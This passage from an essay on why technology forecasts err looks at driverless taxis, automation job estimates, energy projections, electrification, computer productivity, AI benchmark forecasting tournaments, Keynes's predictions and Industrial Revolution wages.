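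The driverless taxi is therefore late. The driverless family car may also be late, or it may never come, and the missed deadlines don't show which. Whether use has grown since the deadline is a better guide. Waymo's rides tripled in a year. One market report had put worldwide revenue from electric air taxis at $1.5 billion for 2025, but Brooks gives the actual figure as zero.

### The 47% figure and the automation alarm of the 1960s

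In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne reported that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two. The Oxford Martin School's *Same as It Ever Was* (2015) notes that an article on why techno-optimists are wrong cited their report.

Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations from a US government database that describes what each job requires. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand as automatable or not. They trained a statistical classifier on those labels, using nine measures of how much an occupation depends on things computers did badly, such as working with the hands in cramped spaces, originality and persuasion. The classifier gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of the workforce.

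An occupation with a million workers and a 75% probability thus adds a million people to the total, although nobody has predicted that any of them will be laid off. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance.

Many readers mistook Frey and Osborne's estimates of the chance that machines could do a job for the share of jobs that would be lost. In September 2017 MarketWatch ran a story saying that robots would take half of today's jobs in 10 to 20 years. Its chart appeared to show the number of US grounds and maintenance workers falling by 95%, from 1 million to 50,000. Frey and Osborne had given landscaping and groundskeeping work a 95% probability of automation, so whoever drew the chart seems to have made this mistake. Brooks objected that no robots were doing this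 work, and that nobody had realistically demonstrated one that could.

Other economists disputed the 47% figure itself. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that only about 9% of US jobs were at high risk. Using surveys of what individual workers do, they found that many people in supposedly automatable occupations also do work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with colleagues and customers. *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published by Chicago Booth Review in 2026, similarly distinguishes the many tasks that AI may take over from the jobs that contain them.

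US employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and more than 155 million in 2025. This growth is strong evidence against reading Frey and Osborne's number as a forecast that half of all jobs would soon be gone. It doesn't refute their estimate, which was of what machines could do, and whose second decade runs until 2033.

Americans had already lived through one such alarm. In the early 1960s productivity grew by more than 3.5% a year for three years, while unemployment stayed high after the recession of 1958. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of 35 intellectuals, activists and technologists, wrote to President Johnson that this was happening because machines were displacing workers and already produced more than Americans could consume. The committee expected productivity to grow even faster and called for a guaranteed income.

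In 1966 President Johnson's national commission on the issue rejected this view, as The American Interest recounts. It found that the jump in productivity was less significant than it had appeared and had causes besides technology. It surveyed the country's 36 largest industries and judged that 16 were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade. It thought unemployment had stayed high because the government hadn't done enough to keep the economy expanding. Unemployment later fell to 3.4% as spending on the Vietnam War rose, which supports that explanation. The committee had mistaken a few years of weak demand for a permanent effect of computers, when the whole country had only about 16,000 of them.

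But the alarm had some basis. After the recession of 1973–74, many factory workers did lose their jobs to automation, and workers in the middle of the wage scale fell behind those at the top and bottom. By then the public debate had moved on. The committee's forecast was too early and far too large. It also predicted the wrong kind of harm, because automation hurt particular groups of workers without making work in general unnecessary.

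### Energy use in the year 2000

Forecasters can also overestimate a quantity without being excited about an invention. In 1972 the US Department of the Interior projected that the country would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000 (an exajoule is a million trillion joules). *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-range energy forecasts, gives the actual figure as 103. The summary from Berkeley Lab, the research institute where two of the three worked, gives 105. The forecast was nearly double either figure.

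Dupree and West made this forecast by extending the growth rate of the previous two decades, 3.6% a year. Over 28 years, that rate multiplies energy use by 1.036²⁸, or about 2.7. Actual use grew by a little over 1% a year, which multiplied it by about 1.4. An error of about two and a half percentage points a year, which might look tolerable in a one-year forecast, made the forecast for 2000 about twice the actual figure.

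The forecasters didn't foresee the oil embargo of 1973 or, more importantly, the response to it. Energy use had risen in step with GDP for decades, and they assumed it always would. Once oil became expensive, companies and households learned to do the same things with less energy. Even forecasters who knew about the embargo underestimated this. Dupree's revised forecast of 1975 was still 172 exajoules for 2000, and in 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast 168, although the energy prices they assumed turned out to be about right. Almost all of the dozens of 1970s forecasts that the Department of Energy collected were too high, so the forecasters had also underestimated their own uncertainty.

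In one sense these people expected too little change. They overestimated energy use because they underestimated how much energy-saving technology would improve and spread.

Other forecasters overlooked limits they could have seen at the time. In the 1960s Starr noticed that the share of US energy used for generating electricity had been growing by 2.6% a year, and he projected from this trend that it would reach 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. Starr's trend would take the share past 100% in about 2027. California's energy planners did better in the 1970s because they looked for a limit. They saw that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, and correctly concluded that electricity demand would grow more slowly.

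High forecasts of electricity demand also helped sell nuclear power. Strauss spoke only for himself when he promised electricity "too cheap to meter", but in 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission published an official forecast that demand would keep growing fast, based on past growth and on optimistic estimates of what nuclear power would cost. Craig and colleagues describe the forecast as designed to sell nuclear plants. Utilities subsidized the early orders, often with government help. After the oil shocks, electricity demand grew by only a few percent a year, the cost of nuclear plants didn't fall as predicted, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped.

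A low forecast could also be right for partly wrong reasons. Amory Lovins, who wanted to show that the country could manage with much less energy, forecast total energy use in 2000 almost exactly. But his scenario had renewable sources supplying 26% of that energy and nuclear power none, while the actual shares were 7% and 22%. Craig and colleagues add that a forecast of trouble may fail because people acted on it. Some of the energy studies of the 1970s did influence policy, which may explain part of their error.

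### Money and attention

Many forecasters, like the Atomic Energy Commission, are promoting what they forecast. Weeks after the 1973 oil embargo began, President Nixon announced a plan to cut US imports to zero by 1980, with a chart that had little or no analysis behind it. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973. In Brooks's account, many Tesla buyers paid in advance for self-driving software because they believed their cars could soon earn money as driverless taxis. The head of one company that makes humanoid robots says they will be in 10% of US households by 2030. According to Brooks, no household technology has ever spread that fast, and these robots haven't yet demonstrated any practical work.

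Bold claims also attract attention when nobody is selling anything. Craig and colleagues describe a survey in which nearly 200 energy experts graded 14 studies from the 1970s and early 1980s on their analysis, the attention they received and their influence. A study's quality had little to do with its influence. One study earned an A for analysis from experts who favored nuclear power and a B− from those who preferred renewables, but both groups gave it a D for attention. Studies with "striking and fiery conclusions" received more attention. The grades for analysis may partly reflect the experts' own views, because they tended to find flaws in the studies they disagreed with.

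Selection of this kind can make forecasts run high even if forecasters as a group have no bias. Suppose a hundred people forecast the effects of an invention, and half guess too high and half too low. If journalists report the ten most dramatic forecasts, the public will probably hear ten overestimates. Some will be forecasts of abundance and others of ruin, since both make good stories.

Forecasts by people with a stake in the outcome can still be correct. Waymo was spending billions of investors' dollars when it promised to expand to Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it kept the promise.

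### Brooks's list and his own record

In 2017, Brooks listed seven errors, including confusing performance with competence and the pattern that Amara's law describes. People also use words such as "learning" that cover many different abilities, assume that exponential growth will continue, and imagine, as films do, that one invention arrives while everything else stays the same. They expect new machines to spread as quickly as new software. They also treat future technology as magic without limits, so no argument can count against it.

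To explain this last error, Brooks imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton couldn't have figured out how it worked, so he might not have guessed that it would need recharging. That's a fair warning, but he might also not have guessed that he could use it to talk to someone on the other side of the world. Not knowing a technology's limits justifies wide uncertainty, but it doesn't favor low expectations over high ones.

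Brooks has tested his own judgment in the same way. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In January 2026 he concluded that they had held up well and had been, overall, "a little too optimistic". He had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Some people called this pessimistic, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He had also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, did so in that period, although Brooks admits that he had no idea what the big thing would be.

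Most of Brooks's predictions give a year before which something will not happen, which helps his score. Such a prediction fails only if the change comes sooner than he expected, and it succeeds even if the change never comes. He can therefore call his date for electric cars wildly optimistic and still count it as correct. He also gives no probabilities and judges his own predictions. His record is good evidence that the executives' deadlines were too early, but it can't show that he knew how long the changes would take.

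Brooks was sometimes too skeptical. He had predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pickup and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo had something that looked like one in San Francisco by the end of 2024, though Brooks doesn't fully count it because people help the cars remotely. The Falcon 9 rocket also surprised him. It had flown 46 times when he began and 582 times eight years later. In 2017 he said that no software could understand a one-page program as well as a student could after a month of classes, and he took this as a sign that AI was far from outdoing people at writing AI systems. The remark was fair then but a poor guide to the next nine years, and by January 2026 he was crediting AI coding assistants with real progress.

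Brooks may again have been too cautious about Waymo. In January he thought the company had a good shot at ten US cities by the end of 2026, and it had reached 15 by late October. In the middle of the year, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he had been right to predict that driverless taxis would not reach 50 major US cities before 2028, though the deadline was still 18 months away. He reasoned that Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027, from ten cities to 50. From 15, it would have to grow a little more than threefold, and the company lists another 15 cities as next. His prediction will probably still turn out to be right, but he declared it correct too soon.

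## Why forecasts of change run too low

Brooks's underestimate of Waymo became clear within a year, but larger underestimates can last for decades because current evidence usually supports them. Skeptics can point to what people do with a new technology now, which is often not much, while optimists have to describe customers who don't exist yet and factories that nobody has designed. The skeptics sound more sensible, and for years they may have better figures.

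### Judging a technology by its first customers

In 1955 IBM earned $47 million from SAGE, a computer system meant to warn the United States of Soviet bombers, and $35 million from other military computing. Businesses paid it only $12 million for programmable computers. These figures come from a book by the IBM veteran Emerson Pugh, cited in Future Perfect's *We’ve been wrong about new technology before. Are we wrong about AI?* (2025). The article gives the hypothetical example of an IBM researcher in 1956 who concludes that computers will matter mainly to the armed forces. Military work brought in 87% of this revenue, which would have supported that conclusion. But by 1958 business computers earned IBM as much as SAGE did, and by 1959 as much as all its military work. By 1963 they brought in most of the company's US revenue.

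A technology's first customers are a poor sample of its later ones. Early computers cost so much that few buyers could justify one without an urgent problem and a large budget, and the Air Force had both. Its money also paid for much of what the industry learned. The first commercial computers were direct copies or adaptations of military machines, according to *Creating the Computer*, a history of the industry. IBM traces Sabre, the automated flight reservation system, to the SAGE air-defense system. The 1955 figures reflected who was paying to develop computers, so they were a poor guide to who would eventually want one.

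The journalist invented this memo, though, and already knew the outcome. A similar memo about nuclear-powered submarines would still be right today, so early military use doesn't show that civilian use will follow.

In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, the economist Paul Krugman (1998), later a Nobel laureate, predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically and that by 2005 or so its economic impact would prove "no greater than the fax machine's". He was arguing against Metcalfe's law, which says that the number of potential connections in a network grows with the square of its size. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Krugman objected that most of these connections were worthless because "most people have nothing to say to each other".

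That is a fair criticism of the formula, since a potential connection need not be valuable. But it was a bad forecast, partly because people turned out to have plenty to say. It also treated the internet as a way to exchange messages, like a fax machine, but people soon used it to shop, bank and watch films.

In the rest of the article, which is less famous, Krugman went back to Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* and counted about a third of their "very likely" innovations as having happened, somewhat fewer than Albright's panel did. He concluded that technology tends to disappoint. He also noticed that the successes were mainly in information processing, yet he predicted disappointment in that field. The overall failure rate was a reasonable basis for doubting forecasts of undersea cities, but the better reference class for the internet was the information-processing forecasts, where Kahn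 and Wiener had done well.

In 2013 Krugman misremembered the line as coming from a playful 1996 New York Times Magazine piece written as if from 2098. Snopes reports that the piece contains no such passage. Krugman told the site that he must have written the 1998 article quickly, that he was trying to be provocative, and that he "got it wrong". He has since defended the half of the forecast that depends on what happened to productivity.

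### How factories waited for the electric motor

A technology can work well for decades before it raises output much, because people first have to rearrange their work around it. The economic historian Paul David made the electrification of American factories the standard example.

*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) traces the slow spread of electricity after Thomas Edison's first central generating stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still made up well under 0.5% of the mechanical power capacity of US factories. Their share was roughly 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it passed half only around 1920. About 3% of homes had electric light at the turn of the century, according to figures from David's earlier work cited in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*. An observer in 1900 who judged electricity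 by its use could have called it a disappointment after almost twenty years.

In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The building needed strong walls to support this equipment. The machines had to stand where the shafts could drive them, even if workers had to carry materials back and forth. A change in one department could require stopping the whole plant.

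At first, owners who bought electric motors mostly kept this arrangement. In a system called group drive, each motor turned one section of shafting, which powered a group of related machines. The motors did part of the work the steam engine had done, and the factory otherwise stayed much the same.

The large gains from electrifying factories came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how, without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building. Managers could arrange machines in the order in which materials needed them and alter one section while the others kept running, so the same equipment produced more. An owner who merely replaced a steam engine with a motor got few of these gains, because they came from redesigning the factory.

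Factory owners waited because their old plants still worked and replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity from regional utilities also became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917. When investment boomed in the 1920s, companies built new plants around unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but in the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

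David adds that a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth most after adoption has passed the halfway mark. Suppose a new method cuts costs by 30%, so that each time another 10% of production switches to it, average costs fall by 3% of their original level. If adoption follows an S-curve, switching is fastest at the halfway point. Just after that point, costs are still falling almost as fast, and because they are already lower, each saving is a larger percentage of them. Productivity growth therefore peaks when about 54% of production has switched. When only 5% has switched, adoption may be doubling every few years while national productivity figures barely move.

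Electrification was only one cause of the American boom of the 1920s, so even a forecaster in 1900 who understood electric motors perfectly would have had to predict immigration law, wages and schooling too. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labor better just as the new factories let them do so. David and Wright think American high schools also helped by supplying workers who could learn new routines. British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s, but TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the war to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. The comparison is rough because Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency for part of that time.

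### Solow's remark and the boom that followed

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This mismatch became known as the Solow paradox. American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, while companies were filling their offices with computers.

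David argued that it was too early for skeptics to conclude from this that computers would never do much for the economy. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. By this measure, computerization in the late 1980s had gone about as far as the electrification of American factories had at the start of the century.

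The economist Daniel Sichel offered a simpler explanation, that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much yet. The stock of hardware grew by about 17% a year between 1987 and 1993, but its earnings came to only about 0.9% of GDP. Software grew by 15% and earned about 0.7%. Multiplying growth by share gives their contribution to annual output growth:

0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.26 percentage points

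David accepts that this may be valid but points out that it doesn't explain why total factor productivity growth had collapsed. A small contribution from computers should have left other sources of growth intact.

His own explanation is that offices, like the early electrified factories, had added the new machine to the old way of working. A personal computer had many possible uses, so each company had to work out which were worthwhile. Even a business letter came to involve choices of format, shared templates, file storage, backups and printer repairs. Owning a computer could cost ten times its purchase price. Customers also gained benefits that were not counted in official output figures, such as being able to reserve flights by telephone all night.

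Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson model this kind of delay as a "productivity J-curve." Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a week. The company buys computers and takes ten people off production for a year to redesign the work. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten are developing better routines. Statisticians record their wages as a cost but don't count the new routines as an investment. When the ten return and the new routines raise everyone's output by 20%, the company makes 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, which exaggerates the improvement. On a graph, the line dips and then climbs above where it started, like a J.

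There is some independent evidence for this hidden investment. In early studies of individual companies, computers seemed to earn implausibly high returns. David reports that most of the excess disappeared when economists also accounted for educated staff, training and reorganization. The companies had been spending heavily on these things, and the early studies had attributed the resulting gains to computers.

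Still, the J-curve is easy to misuse. A technology that never pays off also requires training and reorganization, so an early dip in productivity doesn't show whether gains will follow. David warned of such "blind alleys" and denied that the history of electricity proved a computer boom was inevitable. In 1990, "it's still early" was a good reply to Solow's remark, but like Amara's law, it has the weakness of setting no date.

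In this case the gains did appear. Output per hour in US private business grew by 1.5% a year from 1990 to 1995 and by 2.5% a year from 1995 to 1998, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Krugman had predicted that productivity would drop sharply in 1998. He later admitted he had been wrong to doubt the boom (Econlib, 2014).

The boom faded after about ten years. Robert Gordon, the best-known skeptic about the computer revolution, had expected something like this. In 2000 he estimated that about two-fifths of the acceleration was a temporary effect of a strong economy, and observed that much of the rest came from makers of computers and related equipment. Other economists, including Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, thought his estimate of the temporary part was too high. In a 2016 book, Gordon argued that recent inventions were far less fundamental than those of 1870 to 1940, such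 as electric power and the car.

Krugman now mostly agrees with him. Twenty-five years after the fax machine forecast, Krugman looked at growth in labor productivity and total factor productivity over 25-year periods and found no great boom after the rise of the internet. He concluded that the skeptics had won the argument "hands down". He also doubted that broadband had made a bigger difference than the washing machine, which about one in five American households had in 1920 and almost all had, or could use, by 1970.

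That verdict goes somewhat too far, because a 25-year average hides a ten-year boom among the slow years that followed. If output per hour grows one percentage point a year faster for a decade, it ends up about 10% higher than it would have been, and can stay higher after the extra growth stops. The statistics also can't show how slow growth would have been without the internet. But Gordon was right that the boom was short, and the J-curve gives him some support, because it implies that official figures overstate growth while companies collect the returns on earlier investment.

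People who took Solow's remark as a forecast therefore expected too little, as did Krugman in 1998. Those who expected the boom to last were too optimistic. Krugman (2026) draws on both experiences in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*. He credits the study of electrification with helping economists predict the delayed payoff from computers, and he wants people who apply that example to AI to give equal weight to how early the computer boom ended.

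### Costs that fall every year

Forecasters can also underestimate a technology that improves steadily, even when anyone can look up its progress. Suppose the cost of a device falls by 15% a year for ten years, to 0.85¹⁰, or about 20% of its starting level. A forecaster who expects a fall of 10% a year will predict 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That forecast is more than 70% too high, even though a fall of almost two-thirds sounds bold. The same kind of compounding error, in the opposite direction, threw off the Interior Department's forecast of American energy use.

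*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such errors are common across six technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to split water and make hydrogen. Some forecasts came from structured surveys of experts, and others from four statistical models that projected costs from either the passage of time or how much of the technology had been installed. The researchers generated forecasts as of various past dates, up to ten years back, and compared them with actual costs in 2019.

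CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Union research summary, reports that the median forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The models' medians were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five technologies, and their ranges were much more likely to contain it. The ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a well-calibrated forecaster's range would contain the actual cost about 90% of the time. The experts expected too little progress and were overconfident in their forecasts.

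Experts may make cautious forecasts to avoid embarrassment. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar power has already had such a fall. Embarrassment can't be the whole explanation, because cost forecasts from models, which aren't subject to this pressure, were also too high. The researchers suggest that new climate policies and market forces made costs fall faster than past data implied.

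The finding covers only one period and a group of related technologies, as Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. If governments subsidize solar, wind and electrolysis in the same decade, five underestimates amount to fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. Solar prices also rose slightly in early 2021, when polysilicon became expensive, and Quartz notes that people adopted renewable energy more slowly than its falling cost might suggest. But in October 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* still described many projections as overly pessimistic about costs, especially for solar power and batteries.

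### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

AI is a better test of forecasting than most older technologies because forecasters gave numerical probabilities in advance and someone checked them. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt began collecting forecasts of AI scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, underestimated the scores. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters' estimates remained too low.

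The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some due within a few years and others at the end of the century. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Finally, the organizers merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other and revise their forecasts. The institute rewarded accuracy and written reasons that helped other people forecast better. After all this discussion, the two sides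 still disagreed about the long-run risks.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three of these were about the benchmarks MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which consists of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

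| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Brier score, a forecast of 2.3% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

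The four misses were not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all four outcomes. A forecaster who missed those advances was bound to miss several questions. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities as if the questions were independent would give all four outcomes a chance of about one in 32,000, which makes the forecasts look worse than they were. The timing was also unlucky, since participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The results are best read as one large surprise, for which the experts were better prepared than the superforecasters.

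The experts may have done better on AI because specialists expect more from their own fields, not because they understood AI better. Experts also expected more change than the superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

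Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, always predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Superforecasters may have earned their reputations partly by expecting little change on questions like these, a habit that hurt their accuracy on AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it still showed no sign of beating trend extrapolation.

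Scores on newer benchmarks have risen faster still. The best AI score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles, while the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

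A score near zero can therefore be a poor measure of how far a model is from success. If a puzzle takes ten steps and every step must be right, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves the puzzle about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). At 90% a step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Anyone watching only the final score would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, although the model had been improving all along. Real tests are messier, and developers may also work hardest on whichever test their models are failing. The scores also measure capability but not diffusion.

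The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. The 1% is hard to defend given how the first AI questions turned out.

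## Why good and bad social effects are misjudged

As the world slid into depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. This required growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year, but many people at the time thought rapid progress was over. Friedman found in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) that US output per person was on course for the eightfold increase.

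Keynes was wrong about how people would use this wealth. He thought a fifteen-hour week would be enough to share out the remaining work and keep people content. Full-time American workers had cut their average week from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. Another cut of the same size would have left them at 25 hours, so Keynes expected a much larger drop than the trend implied. The average week fell to just under 39 hours by 1970, then stopped falling. In 2012 it was 38.5 hours, the same as in 1980.

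Friedman attributes this mainly to inequality. The median American family's income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3% a year from 1973 to 2012. At the slower rate, income would rise by about a third in a century. Most families therefore never got Keynes's imagined choice between much more money and much more free time. The timing fits, since the trends in incomes and the workweek both changed in the early 1970s. But well-paid Americans, who did get large raises, haven't switched to fifteen-hour weeks either. Keynes himself noted that people's desire to be better off than their neighbors might be insatiable, and he may have given this too little weight.

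He was also unsure whether leisure would be good for people. He wrote of it "with dread", expected something like a general nervous breakdown, and pointed to rich people who had free time and were miserable. A forecaster who correctly predicted both the growth and the hours would still have had to decide whether the result was an improvement.

Growth has a past trend that a forecaster can extend. Whether people end up better off is harder to project because it depends on who receives the gains, what people do with new tools, and how they respond to trouble. It also depends on the difference between benefits and harms, where small errors in either estimate can cause a large error in the result. Suppose an invention brings benefits worth 100 and harms worth 90. A forecaster who estimates the benefits at 90 and the harms at 99 is off by only 10% on each, but concludes that the invention does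 more harm than good. The scored collections of old forecasts don't directly test whether it is harder to predict if an effect will be good or bad overall than to predict its size, since their graders mostly asked whether events had happened. The case that it is harder rests on examples and on how the errors arise.

### Workers in the Industrial Revolution

Output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). The title refers to Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described industrialists growing rich while their workers lived in misery. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Someone who started work at fifteen in 1780 would have been 75 by the time wages began to catch up.

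Allen explains the delay with a model in which new machines made capital more valuable. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to more than 20% in the middle of the 19th. Capital's share of national income also rose, from about 20% to over 40%. In this account, owners invested part of these profits in more machines and factories, and wages rose along with output once there was enough capital to make full use of the inventions.

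Other economic historians dispute both the figures and the explanation. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) used newer estimates of national output and found a smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16% and real wages by about 12%. He concludes that productivity and living standards both grew slowly, and that employers did not take a much larger share at workers' expense.

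Part of the disagreement is about which prices to use. Suppose a worker's pay rises by 20% while the price of what workers buy, such as food, rises by 10%. The worker can buy about 9% more (1.20 ÷ 1.10 = 1.09). If the price of what the country produces, such as cotton cloth, falls by 10% over the same period, the higher pay buys 33% more of that output (1.20 ÷ 0.90 = 1.33). The first figure measures the worker's standard of living. The second is the right one for measuring how employers and workers divided the proceeds. Crafts calculates that labor's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas in Allen's estimates it fell to 44.4%. Profits took a growing share in both accounts, but Crafts finds that this came mainly at the expense of landowners.

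Estimates of wages vary even more. *Unreal Wages* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) uses data on workers hired by the year, because historians who start from daily wages must guess how many days people worked. Its figures imply that real earnings rose 35% between 1780 and 1840, while Gregory Clark's imply 46.5%. Allen rejects Clark's series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of these higher estimates. Charles Feinstein, whose wage data Allen and Crafts both use, also adjusted for unemployment, family size and the costs of urban life. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, according to a summary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

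Wages may also have stagnated for a reason that had little to do with machines. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth, which left more workers competing for a fixed amount of land. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries the extra population would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Compared with that, a gain of 12% in fifty years was "quite a good outcome". The wage record can therefore count against industrialization if wages are compared with what owners gained, or for it if they are compared with what would have happened without it.

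Some economists now cite this period as a warning about AI, and Crafts thinks they need a different example. He may be right about labor's overall share, but national averages can hide severe losses. Britain's handloom weavers lost more than half their earnings in the early 19th century as power looms spread. Life expectancy at birth in Manchester and Liverpool was under 30 in the early 1840s, against about 40 in England as a whole.

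### The internet and democracy

People also misjudge whether a technology's effects will be good or bad because they imagine only one group using it. In June 1989, Ronald Reagan said that the revolution in communications had started an irrepressible march toward democracy in the communist world, according to the catalog entry for Learning on Screen's *Ronald Reagan speech at Guildhall in London* (1989). The Chinese army had crushed the Tiananmen Square protests nine days earlier, but the fall of the Berlin Wall that November made Reagan's forecast seem correct.

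The best-known later version comes from President Bill Clinton's March 2000 speech, *Remarks by President Clinton on U.S.-China Trade Relations*. CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* describes the speech as his clearest statement of the theory that economic integration would lead to political freedom. Clinton predicted that "liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem", and compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jello to the wall. He also argued that the government would have fewer ways to control people as they left state factories and state housing.

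The speech was more careful than those quotations suggest. Clinton said that joining the World Trade Organization would not create a free society in China overnight or guarantee political reform. He also cited people with far more at stake than he had, including Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, and Ren Wanding, a human rights campaigner whom China had imprisoned twice.

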